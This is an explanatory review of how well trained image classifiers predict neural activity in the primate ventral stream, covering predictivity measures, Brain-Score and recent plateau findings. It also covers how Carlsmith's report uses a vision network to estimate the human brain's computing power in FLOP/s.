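# Deep networks as models of the visual cortex and as evidence about the brain's computing power

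## How closely do trained networks predict activity in the visual cortex?

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Around 2012 they became good at recognising objects in photographs, and neuroscientists soon found that activity inside them measurably resembles the activity of neurons in the visual areas of a monkey's brain. These networks were the first models that could predict the activity of individual neurons in the higher visual areas with some accuracy. The finding also interested AI forecasters, who want to know how much computing power a machine needs to do what a human brain does. A network that can stand in for part of the brain offers one way to estimate that.

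Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, because there is no agreed count of the operations that neurons perform. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), therefore considered several indirect methods. One of them, the functional method, takes the computation used by an artificial system that can already do the job of some part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. The visual cortex is an obvious candidate, but applying the method to it requires some reason to think that the network and the cortex do the same job. One reason is the networks' high accuracy on photographs. Another is that their internal activity is similar to the cortex's, which is more surprising because the people who built the most accurate networks were not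 aiming for it. A network could have both and still use far more or far less computation than the neurons do.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Training a network takes a total number of FLOP, while running it takes a certain number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith writes large numbers in the form 1e15, meaning 1 followed by 15 zeros. ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Classifying ten pictures a second would take about 1e11 FLOP/s.

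### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

Object recognition in primates depends on a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. Signals from the eye reach area V1 first, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V4 supplies most of IT's input from the rest of the cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles and locations. Together, IT neurons encode an object's identity, so a simple weighted sum of their activity can distinguish a face from a chair even when either has moved, turned or shrunk. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* that models of V1 already worked fairly well at the time, but attempts to predict V4 and IT had mostly failed.

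A convolutional neural network (CNN) has a similar layout, partly because its inventors drew on studies of the visual cortex. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of numbers. At each position, the network multiplies these numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results, so a filter for vertical edges gives a high output wherever the image has a vertical edge. The layer then suppresses weak outputs, merges neighbouring ones and rescales the result. The next layer does the same to the output of the first. After several layers, a single unit responds to fairly complicated features across a large part of the image.

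### Measuring the match

Neural predictivity is the usual measure of how well a network's activity matches that of neurons. There is no reason to expect individual units to correspond to individual neurons, so the measure compares each neuron with a mixture of units.

Recording comes first. Experimenters implant electrodes in V4 or IT, show the animal an image for a tenth of a second and count the spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, over a short window afterwards. They repeat each image and average the counts, which leaves one number per image for each recording site. Then they run the same images through the network and note the output of the units in some layer. For each site they look for the weights that best turn those outputs into the site's responses:

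predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …

Researchers fit the weights on some of the images and test the predictions on the rest, because a weighted sum of enough units can reproduce almost any set of responses used to fit it.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the fit gives a weight of 3 to unit A and a weight of 1 to unit B, and that four new images then produce these numbers:

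| New image (invented) | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The correlation between the network's predictions and the neuron's recorded responses is 0.6. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the network accounts for, which is 36%.

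That figure still needs a correction for noise. A neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same picture, and a model given only the picture cannot predict that variation. The part of the neuron's variation that repeats across showings is called the explainable variance. If 72% of this neuron's variation repeats, the network has explained 0.36 ÷ 0.72, or half, of the explainable variance. Researchers compute this for every site and report the median.

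A network can explain much of the explainable variance in a neuron's activity but little of the total, since the explainable part may be small. Carlsmith cites V1 recordings that Cadena and colleagues published in 2019. Only about half of the 307 neurons had more than 15% of their variation tied to the picture, and in those the average was about 28%. A network explained 51.6% of that explainable part, or roughly a seventh of the total.

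### The 2014 experiment

Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) on an unrelated natural background. The objects' position, size and orientation varied widely, which made the test hard. A readout from V4 recognised the objects about as well as a readout from IT when they hardly varied, but did much worse when they varied a lot. The IT readout still performed about as well as human observers at high variation.

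The team then generated thousands of candidate CNNs, each one to three layers deep, which is small by today's standards. Fifty-seven parameters set each network's design, including the ranges from which its filter weights were randomly drawn. Of the candidates, 2,016 had randomly chosen parameters, 2,043 came from a search for designs that categorised objects well, and 1,876 came from a search for designs that predicted IT well.

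Networks that categorised objects better also predicted activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly drawn networks and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorisation, although that optimisation used no neural data. The best of the optimised networks predicted IT activity as well as networks selected for predicting it, but the networks selected for predicting IT activity did not categorise objects as well. Task performance was a much better guide to which networks would resemble the cortex than any single design parameter.

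To get closer to human performance, the team built a larger network using hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), which searches for specialised sub-networks and combines them. They ran the search on images whose objects, categories and backgrounds differed from those in the test images. The HMO model had four layers and 1,250 outputs, and it recognised objects in the test images as well as a readout from the IT recordings did. The team used neural data only in the last step, the weighted sum, and not to build the model.

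The model's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7% in V4, against 34.1% for the best competing model. The V4 result is arguably more telling, because the search had judged networks only by their final output, yet an intermediate layer came to match an intermediate area of the brain.

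A system can, however, predict IT to some extent just by recognizing categories. Some sites respond more to faces than to anything else, so any system that can tell which images contain faces will partly predict those sites, however it works. To measure how well category alone predicts responses, Yamins and colleagues tested "ideal observers", hypothetical models with perfect knowledge of the category labels. These predicted IT better than chance but significantly less well than the HMO model did, and they explained effectively none of the variance in V4. Recognizing categories therefore doesn't fully account for the network's success. The network also captured some of the variation within categories, such as the difference in a site's response to two faces, or to one chair from two angles.

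The network left about half the explainable variance at single sites unexplained. The team also tested whether its predictions reproduce which pairs of images evoke similar activity across all the IT sites. The agreement came close to the limit set by noise in the recordings. They inferred that much of the variance missing at single sites may not matter for recognising objects. That is plausible for recognition of this kind, but the result is weaker evidence about anything else IT does, since an animal that sees a pasted object for a tenth of a second has little occasion to do more than recognise it.

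### Brain-Score

Within a few years there were dozens of well-known image classifiers but no common way to compare them with the brain. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *Brain-Score* and opened a website where researchers could submit networks for scoring.

The first version had three components. Two measured how well a network predicted the activity of neurons in V4 and IT, using recordings from 88 V4 and 168 IT neurons in two macaques that were shown 2,560 images about 50 times each. The third measured whether a network had difficulty with the same images and confused the same objects as people did, so a network that made no mistakes would not get full marks. The human data came from 1,472 people online, who saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown.

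Brain-Score was the average of a model's V4, IT and behaviour scores. For DenseNet-169, the top-scoring model, that is (0.663 + 0.606 + 0.378) ÷ 3 = 0.549. The V4 and IT scores are correlations, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2014 percentages. A correlation of 0.606 in IT corresponds to about 37% of the variance before any correction for noise. Schrimpf and colleagues used the consistency of the data across repeats to estimate the practical maximum for each score, which was 0.892 for V4, 0.817 for IT and 0.497 for behaviour.

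Some of the 2018 results follow. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy is how often the network's first guess among 1,000 categories is right.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| CORnet-S | 74.7% | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |
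| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |
| Best MobileNet | 69.8% | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.377 | 0.527 |
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |

The top three models have nearly equal scores. CORnet-S is unusual among them because Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues designed it to imitate the brain's anatomy, as described in *CORnet*. It has four areas, assigned in advance to V1, V2, V4 and IT, and each passes its output back through itself several times. Leading classifiers at the time had well over 100 layers, while the cortex has perhaps four to eight stages.

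In the early result that attracted the most notice, accuracy and Brain-Score rose together among networks below 70% on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.92. Above 70% there was no significant correlation, and PNASNet, the most accurate network in the comparison, ranked thirteenth on Brain-Score. Kubilius and colleagues had argued that the trend of 2014 "cannot hold forever" without further guidance from neuroscience. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues said they could not tell whether the networks were levelling off or whether recordings from two monkeys were too limited to show further progress. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) later reported that predictions of IT were getting worse as accuracy improved.

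Nearly three quarters of the improvement in Brain-Score between AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and DenseNet-169 came from the behavioural score. The IT score rose only from 0.589 to 0.606. The best MobileNet, from a family designed to use little enough computation to run on phones, scored 0.590 on IT, while the much larger ResNet-152 scored 0.589. It is therefore difficult to infer the brain's computing needs from neural resemblance, since networks that need very different amounts of computation can resemble the brain about equally well.

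These scores date from 2018, and the benchmark soon changed. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a composite score with a fourth measure, the timing of responses in IT. The regression used to compute the scores has lasted longer. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (November 2026) still follows the 2018 procedure, even using the same number of components in the fit.

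### Why the match exists

According to Carlsmith's summary, Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo, who both worked on the 2014 experiment, think that hierarchical networks, including CNNs and the ventral stream, can efficiently learn only a few ways of recognising objects. In their view, evolution and development led the brain to one of these, and training leads an artificial network to the same one or a similar one. This would explain the oddest feature of the 2014 results, that networks selected for categorising well also resembled IT, even though they weren't selected for that resemblance.

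*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined which images of objects each of 162 vision models represents as similar, and broke each model's pattern of similarity into 50 dimensions. Some dimensions recurred in many models. People could usually name these, often as an object concept such as animals or food, and models that had more of them better predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The brain therefore seems to share some of these dimensions. Differences in architecture, training objective, training data, size and performance did not explain why the shared dimensions emerge, which counts against the view that success at the task makes networks and brains converge.

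Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that explained variance shows much. According to the non-verbatim notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), Kording granted that simple models describe 30% of the variance in V1. But he added that one can describe half the variance in a computer's transistors just by realising that the computer is off at night, without learning anything about what it computes. Some V1 neurons might stay silent until a certain feature of the image triggers a particular kind of analysis, and scientists who do not know this would classify them as edge detectors.

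Kording was talking about simple models of V1, not deep networks and IT, and for IT the ideal-observer test partly answers his objection. Category labels are the closest equivalent in that experiment to knowing that the computer is off, a single crude fact that predicts many neurons at once. The HMO model did considerably better than the labels, and its predictions of the population pattern also held up for object categories left out of the fit. The objection could still hold, because images may contain subtler regularities that any competent vision system would pick up, and these could predict half of a neuron's explainable variance without showing how the neuron arrives at its response.

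*System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared very different architectures after training on ImageNet and found almost equal scores, with a standard deviation of 0.016 in IT. This result fits both Yamins and DiCarlo's view, in which the networks have found the same solution, and Kording's, in which the measure may be too blunt to tell different solutions apart.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 image and video models against functional MRI scans of ten people watching three-second clips. Functional MRI gives a much coarser signal than electrodes. When the team predicted the scans using weighted sums of the models' activity, the best models equalled or beat predictions from other people's brains, leaving almost no room for improvement on that measure. The team then set a harder test, based on how similar each visual area is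 to all the others. Each area has a characteristic profile of similarities that is stable from person to person, and a network layer that corresponded to the area ought to reproduce it. Even top-ranked models often failed to, and models with practically equal prediction scores differed sharply on this test. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough to identify a useful tool for predicting brain activity, but that a claim to have modelled the cortex's computation may need stronger evidence.

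## Do more accurate networks still make better models of the visual cortex?

Image classifiers have kept getting more accurate since 2018, and a few now beat people on ImageNet, but their predictions of neural activity have stopped improving. Two research groups have measured this in detail. One finds that the match with the cortex is getting worse, and the other finds that it has levelled off.

### The case for a decline

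Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks with primates on three benchmarks. On the first, Brain-Score's test of IT, networks' predictions improved as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that accuracy, the best available predictions got worse as accuracy increased.

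The second benchmark uses maps of which parts of a picture excite each neuron, made by recording from monkeys as they looked at different points of the picture. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of classifiers from a public software library on these data. Of the classifiers, 111 (30%) recognised objects about as accurately as people do, and four did better. Here too, the match with IT rose with accuracy and then fell. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy, matched IT only as well as a MobileNet from 2019.

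The third benchmark compares networks with people, rather than with neurons, on which parts of a photograph matter. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the regions they thought important for recognising the object. Researchers can compute a similar map for a network by measuring how strongly each pixel affects its decision. The network closest to people captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well and relied more on features such as background texture. Linsley and colleagues think this may explain the decline in IT, because with enough data a network finds cues that work on internet photographs but that a primate's visual system would struggle to use.

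They also looked for design choices that went with a better match to the second set of recordings. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data each went with a better match. Among the more accurate networks, nothing they checked went with a better match, including the number of layers, the architecture and the training data.

Linsley and Serre had first reported the decline with other colleagues in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, which also proposes a remedy. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right label, and "harmonised" training adds a penalty when the network's map of important pixels differs from a map made by people. The team trained six networks of different designs this way, using human maps from ClickMe for 200,000 images. On average, the six predicted IT significantly better than the best ordinary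 network in all three sets of recordings, and they did not follow the trade-off between accuracy and neural match.

The harmonised training used no neural data, so the gain is hard to dismiss as overfitting. The gain also suggests that the problem lies more in what networks learn from their training images than in their architecture. However, the test was small, with 95 neurons in two monkeys that each saw only 14 pictures, and all the neurons lay in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces.

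### The case for a plateau

Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a trend among them. To avoid this problem, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks themselves for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. The designs ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how to combine information between them. The training sets ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They then scored each network against neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on Brain-Score's behavioural test.

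They summarised the results with two curves:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

C is the network's training computation in FLOP, divided by 1e13. A score of 1 is the highest that the noise in the data allows. The exponents are negative, so the subtracted term shrinks as C grows. Neural alignment therefore approaches a limit of 0.48, while behavioural alignment approaches 1.

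Take a training run of 1e19 FLOP, about what ResNet-152 needed. C is then 1e6, and 1e6 to the power −0.16 is 0.11. Multiplying by 0.55 gives 0.06, which leaves a neural alignment of 0.42. The same steps give the other entries:

| Training FLOP | C | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 1e6 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1e21 | 1e8 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

On the fitted curves, a hundred times more computation adds about 0.03 to neural alignment and 0.15 to behavioural alignment. A network's mistakes can therefore become noticeably more like a primate's while its activity hardly becomes more like the cortex's. These figures are calculated from rounded fits rather than measured directly.

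Even the behavioural curve climbs slowly, reaching 0.9 only at around 1e32 FLOP. That is ten trillion times the compute used to train ResNet-152, and rounding in the exponent alone could change the figure by more than a factor of ten. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

The plateau also appeared when they trained networks without labels. Adding training images improved the match to the brain more than enlarging the networks did. They estimate that, with ten times the computation, the best match would come from using about five times as many images and a network twice as large.

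### Decline or plateau?

Some of the disagreement comes from how each group drew its trend. Linsley and colleagues drew a line through the networks with the best neural scores at each level of accuracy, and such a line can slope downward. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve that can flatten but not fall, so it could not have shown a decline. They also plotted neural alignment directly against accuracy and saw it level off there too, but their neural score pools four visual areas, which might hide a decline confined to IT.

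The choice of networks may also matter. Many recent classifiers learned from internet-scale collections, and a decline among them wouldn't necessarily appear in networks trained only on ImageNet or EcoSet. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 ready-made networks, including some trained on far larger collections, and found the same plateau.

A plateau is a safer conclusion than a decline. Even Linsley and colleagues describe the match in their 2025 abstract as "plateauing" and, in some cases, worsening. In one of the examples from 2023, a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted IT as well as one with 84.9%, which fits a plateau just as well as a decline. The most accurate networks may still be worse at predicting IT, but it would take larger recordings to establish this.

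### What a predictivity score can establish

Much of this evidence comes from the same few monkeys. The 2014 experiment, the first version of Brain-Score, Linsley and colleagues' first benchmark and Gokce and Schrimpf's curves all use one set of IT recordings from two macaques, so any agreement among their results partly reflects the shared data.

A more basic problem is that very different networks get the same score. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine classifiers with functional MRI scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.24 million and 138 million parameters. For every pair of pictures, the team measured how much the activity differed in human IT and in the network, then checked whether the two sets of differences agreed.

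Training the networks on ImageNet increased the explainable variance they accounted for by 57%. Reweighting their features to fit the brain scans then increased it by 124%. After both steps, all nine networks did equally well, regardless of depth. The larger gain came from the fitting, which suggests that the networks had learned features that IT also uses, but in the wrong proportions. A high score therefore depends partly on the fitting. Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared design, many successive layers of local filters, matters more than their differences.

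Networks that give almost identical answers can still differ in how well they predict IT. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of trained networks in small steps to make their predictions of IT better or worse. They chose steps that barely affected the output and corrected any drift after each one. One of the networks was the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million weights. Its IT score was 0.618 when steered towards worse predictions and 0.719 when steered towards better ones, while its first choice of label stayed the same for at least 94% of images. That gap of 0.101 is larger than the range of about 0.075 across seven different architectures scored in the same way.

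That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the team steered on the same images and neurons that they used for the score. On held-out images and neurons, the gap was 0.039, about half the spread between architectures, which is still large for networks that do practically the same thing. A network's place on the leaderboard therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions its training happened to reach.

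The result does not refute Yamins and DiCarlo's idea that there are few efficiently learnable ways of recognising objects, because Huang and colleagues had to search for their alternatives deliberately. Ordinary training may well keep finding the same few solutions. If so, trained networks could resemble each other as much because of the training method's biases as because of what the task requires, and nobody knows whether evolution has the same biases.

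### Testing the measure against other brains

If prediction scores cannot separate good models from bad ones, one remedy is to compare what can be predicted from a network with what can be predicted from another person's brain. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this using functional MRI scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset of eight people who had all seen the same 515 photographs several times. In each visual area from V1 to V4, they identified activity patterns that they could predict reliably from one set of showings to another, then checked which of these patterns they could recover from another person's brain activity or from a network.

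There were few such patterns, and on average the first three carried 88.6% of the total weight, so a model can score well by recovering only a few. Another person's brain recovered nearly all of the leading pattern (0.959 on a scale from 0 to 1) and most of the top ten (0.868). Nakamura and colleagues also tested four network designs, each with trained weights and with random weights. In some cases the two versions predicted the brain about equally accurately but recovered different patterns, which the usual score would not have shown.

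On Höfling and colleagues' similarity-profile test, every model matched human brains less closely than human brains matched one another. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly for most areas. Features grow more complex along the visual system, so a weighted sum of a good V1 model's features should not predict higher areas well. The V-JEPA models predicted V1 and the higher areas about equally well, which makes them useful for forecasting brain activity but is a reason to doubt that any of their layers works like V1.

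### Do untrained networks do as well?

An untrained network has random weights and cannot recognise anything, so if it predicts neural responses well, that is because of its architecture or the images. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some architectures, including ResNets, had fairly high neural alignment before any training, but their behavioural alignment was close to zero. Other researchers have reported that some untrained networks predict responses in V1 as well as trained ones do, or better.

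Some of those reports may result from how researchers process the data. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined their own earlier result of this kind, which used scans of three people who saw 720 object photographs. The original analysis had left in a pattern of activity common to all the pictures, and removing it cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with its standard processing, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. When Leutenegger put the common pattern back, the untrained network led by 0.116 and was ahead in all eight people.

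When Leutenegger fitted weights to predict each point in the scans, the trained network came out ahead in both datasets. But a baseline that recorded only brightness and local contrast beat every network in that comparison. These were small networks trained on 32-pixel images, so the best models of V1 might do better. Still, the baseline's success makes it harder to infer from a high V1 score that a network and the brain share a mechanism.

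In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) went further and used no trained vision network. They had an AI agent write image features as ordinary code and revise them over 600 rounds according to how well they predicted brain scans. The final program has 865 lines and performs 14 kinds of computation, such as measuring edges, colour contrast and the curvature of contours. Only the last step, the weighted sum, involved fitting. On scans from a different dataset, the program matched AlexNet in the early visual areas, with a correlation of 0.443.

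The program fell behind AlexNet further along the ventral stream, with a correlation of 0.317 against 0.391. Mehta and colleagues think this is because the agent wrote many shallow computations side by side and failed to build a deep hierarchy. Mahner and colleagues also found signs that learning matters for the higher areas. The dimensions that recur across trained models, and that are associated with better predictions of macaque IT, were almost absent from untrained networks. The case for learned features is thus strongest in the areas where the 2014 experiment first supported it, although AlexNet dates from 2012.

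## How is a vision network turned into an estimate of the brain's computing power?

A network's score for predicting neurons' responses is the share of variance it explains, and even a high score can't be converted into FLOP/s. To estimate the whole brain's computing power, Carlsmith started from the computation needed to run a vision network and then guessed what share of the brain's work the network does.

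The report grew out of arguments that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had made as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, rather than the minimum needed. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists. If the existing bridge has 100,000 bricks, the builder knows that 100,000 are enough, but not whether half as many would be.

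He considered four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes the computing power of an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses physics to calculate the maximum number of operations the brain could perform on its power supply of about 20 watts. The communication method infers the brain's computing power by comparing how fast brains and computers move information.

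Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Synapses therefore receive 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second in total. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He uses the visual cortex estimate mainly to check this range.

### The calculation

Carlsmith's reasoning for the visual cortex amounts to this formula:

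whole-brain FLOP/s = (network FLOP/s × factor needed to reach human level) ÷ (share of the visual cortex used for the task × visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons)

If a network does the same job as a hundredth of the brain, the whole brain should need a hundred times as much computation as the network. The factor on the top line adjusts for the network doing that job worse than a person.

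The network is EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use few operations. It uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. Its top five guesses include the right ImageNet label about 95% of the time, and at least one careful human annotator has scored 94.9% on the same test. The neuroscientist Won Mok Shim told Carlsmith that researchers broadly agree people can recognise about ten images a second. Running the network at that rate takes 1e10 FLOP/s.

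For the low estimate, Carlsmith supposes that human-level classification would take ten times more computation, or 1e11 FLOP/s, and that it uses 10% of the visual cortex's capacity. He puts the visual cortex at 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.1–1% of the brain. Dividing 1e11 FLOP/s by that range gives 1e13–1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The other two rows work the same way, except that the high estimate assumes the task uses 1% of the capacity of V1 alone, which has perhaps 0.3–3% of the brain's neurons.

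| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain | Factor to reach human level | Network FLOP/s after the factor | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 | 1e11 | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 1e12 | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 1e13 | 3e16–3e17 |

The tenfold spread within each row comes entirely from the neuron count. The spread between rows, a factor of about 3,000 from the low estimate to the high one, comes from the other two assumptions.

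### Measured and made-up inputs

The amount of computation the network uses is the only input to the estimate that is known precisely. Ten images a second is a reasonable convention, although people do better than chance on pictures shown for 13 milliseconds.

The neuron counts are rougher. A 1995 estimate gives human V1 about 300 million neurons, but newer counts in chimpanzees suggest 1 to 3 billion. Carlsmith found no good count for the human visual cortex as a whole and calls his range of 1 to 10 billion a rough estimate. The upper end would be more than half of the neurons in the cortex. That seemed high to him, though Kording had told Open Philanthropy that roughly half of the brain's hardware processes vision.

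Carlsmith describes the two remaining inputs, the share of the visual cortex and the factor for human-level performance, as "very made-up". Some of the factors have a rationale. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while about a million nerve cells carry signals out of the eye, which suggests the factor of 10. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation needed by BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. The factor of 1,000 allows for another tenfold improvement on BiT-L, and Carlsmith says he pulled it out of thin air.

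### Where neural predictivity enters

A neural score is first used earlier in the argument, as a reason to think that a classifier and the visual cortex do some of the same work. It is not part of the formula.

It also suggests how large the share might be. For *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) recorded from V1 in two monkeys while showing them a rapid sequence of photographs and synthetic textures. They then predicted the responses from each layer of VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The fifth of its 16 convolutional layers gave the best predictions, explaining 51.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for the first.

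In an endnote to the report published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith turns this into a figure for V1 as a whole. Counting nothing for the neurons that responded too unreliably to study, he multiplies the share of neurons left, the share of their variation tied to the picture and the share of that which the network explained:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7%

Carlsmith presents this as a loose attempt, and his high estimate uses 1% of V1 instead. Replacing 1% with 7% would lower that estimate to about 5e15 to 5e16 FLOP/s. But explained variance is a poor measure of a share of computing capacity, because a network can predict a neuron's activity without performing the computation that produced it, or perform the same computation in a form that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

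The 7% also depends on how researchers fit the weights. Cadena and colleagues constrained theirs, for example by favouring solutions that use few units. Without any constraints, the same layer explained only 33% of the explainable variance in the same neurons, which would lower Carlsmith's figure to less than 5%.

Small networks can also predict V1 well. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes small models fitted directly to neural recordings, mostly from mice. Du's *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* reports that these models explain 70% of the neural variance in V1. As in the monkey experiment, the mouse analysis covers only the neurons that responded reliably (14,504 of 29,608), so the 70% figure leaves out about half the recorded cells.

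The recent plateau in neural predictivity affects only one part of the calculation, the share of the visual cortex that the network is assumed to cover. The plateau gives less reason to assume that a more accurate classifier covers a larger share, and doubts about what the predictivity scores measure make any particular share harder to defend. EfficientNet-B2 still needs 1e9 FLOP per image, so if the share is a tenth of what Carlsmith assumed, the whole-brain estimate rises tenfold.

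### Objections to the scaling step

The visual cortex does much more than classify pictures. In mice, V1 activity also reflects the animal's own movements and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. Human V1 can fill in missing parts of a moving pattern. V1 neurons also keep learning, while a trained classifier's weights stay fixed. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020) reports her view that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system does. People see a three-dimensional space full of things they can move around and use, and Storrs guesses that recognition is built on top of that.

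Carlsmith chooses a small share. He argues that it can't be vanishingly small, because the overlap has to be big enough for electrodes and brain scanners to detect the parallels between networks and cortex. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, because very different networks have turned out to predict the brain about equally well, and a program of hand-written image features has matched AlexNet in the early visual areas. Noticeable parallels may therefore need less shared computation than they once seemed to.

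A deeper objection is that there may be no such share to estimate. Carlsmith, who credits the idea to Nick Beckstead, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, compares the question to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Both help to move a load, but it would be odd to answer that the exact fraction is uncertain but must be at least a millionth. Carlsmith suggests that the share of spikes or signalling energy used for a task might be a loose guide, but he has no full reply to the objection and calls it his biggest hesitation about the numbers.

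The experts he consulted disagreed about how much this matters. Adam Marblestone, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, said that nobody knows how complicated the visual system's task is, which makes any estimate from current networks highly uncertain. Storrs was more hopeful about V1, and thought the computation needed for its essential functions could be estimated to within a couple of orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 100.

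Even for classification alone, it is unclear what counts as human-level performance. ImageNet tests use 1,000 categories, while one liberal estimate is that people can recognise 30,000 kinds of object, not counting particular objects such as a favourite mug. Networks also generalise badly. On ObjectNet, a test set built to remove biases found in ordinary photo collections, object recognisers performed 40–45% worse than on other benchmarks, although the BiT-L network recovered part of the loss. Small changes to an image that a person would ignore can also make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich.

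Networks were over five percentage points more accurate than people when both had a fifth of a second to look at undistorted colour photographs. People generally did better once the experimenters altered the images, and Carlsmith finds the human advantages more impressive overall. He intends his factors of 10 to 1,000 to cover the gap, but admits that the true factor could be higher. A network would not need to make the same mistakes as people to qualify, since the estimate concerns only how well it performs.

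Choosing another task also changes the result. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in a picture, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it in the middle row with nothing else changed would give 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s, above the whole mechanistic range. Carlsmith accepts that the choice could add a few orders of magnitude, and notes that it would raise its own questions about what counts as human level. To be consistent, the share of the visual cortex that the network stands for should also increase, because a network that locates objects does more of what the visual cortex does. That would cancel some of the increase in the estimate.

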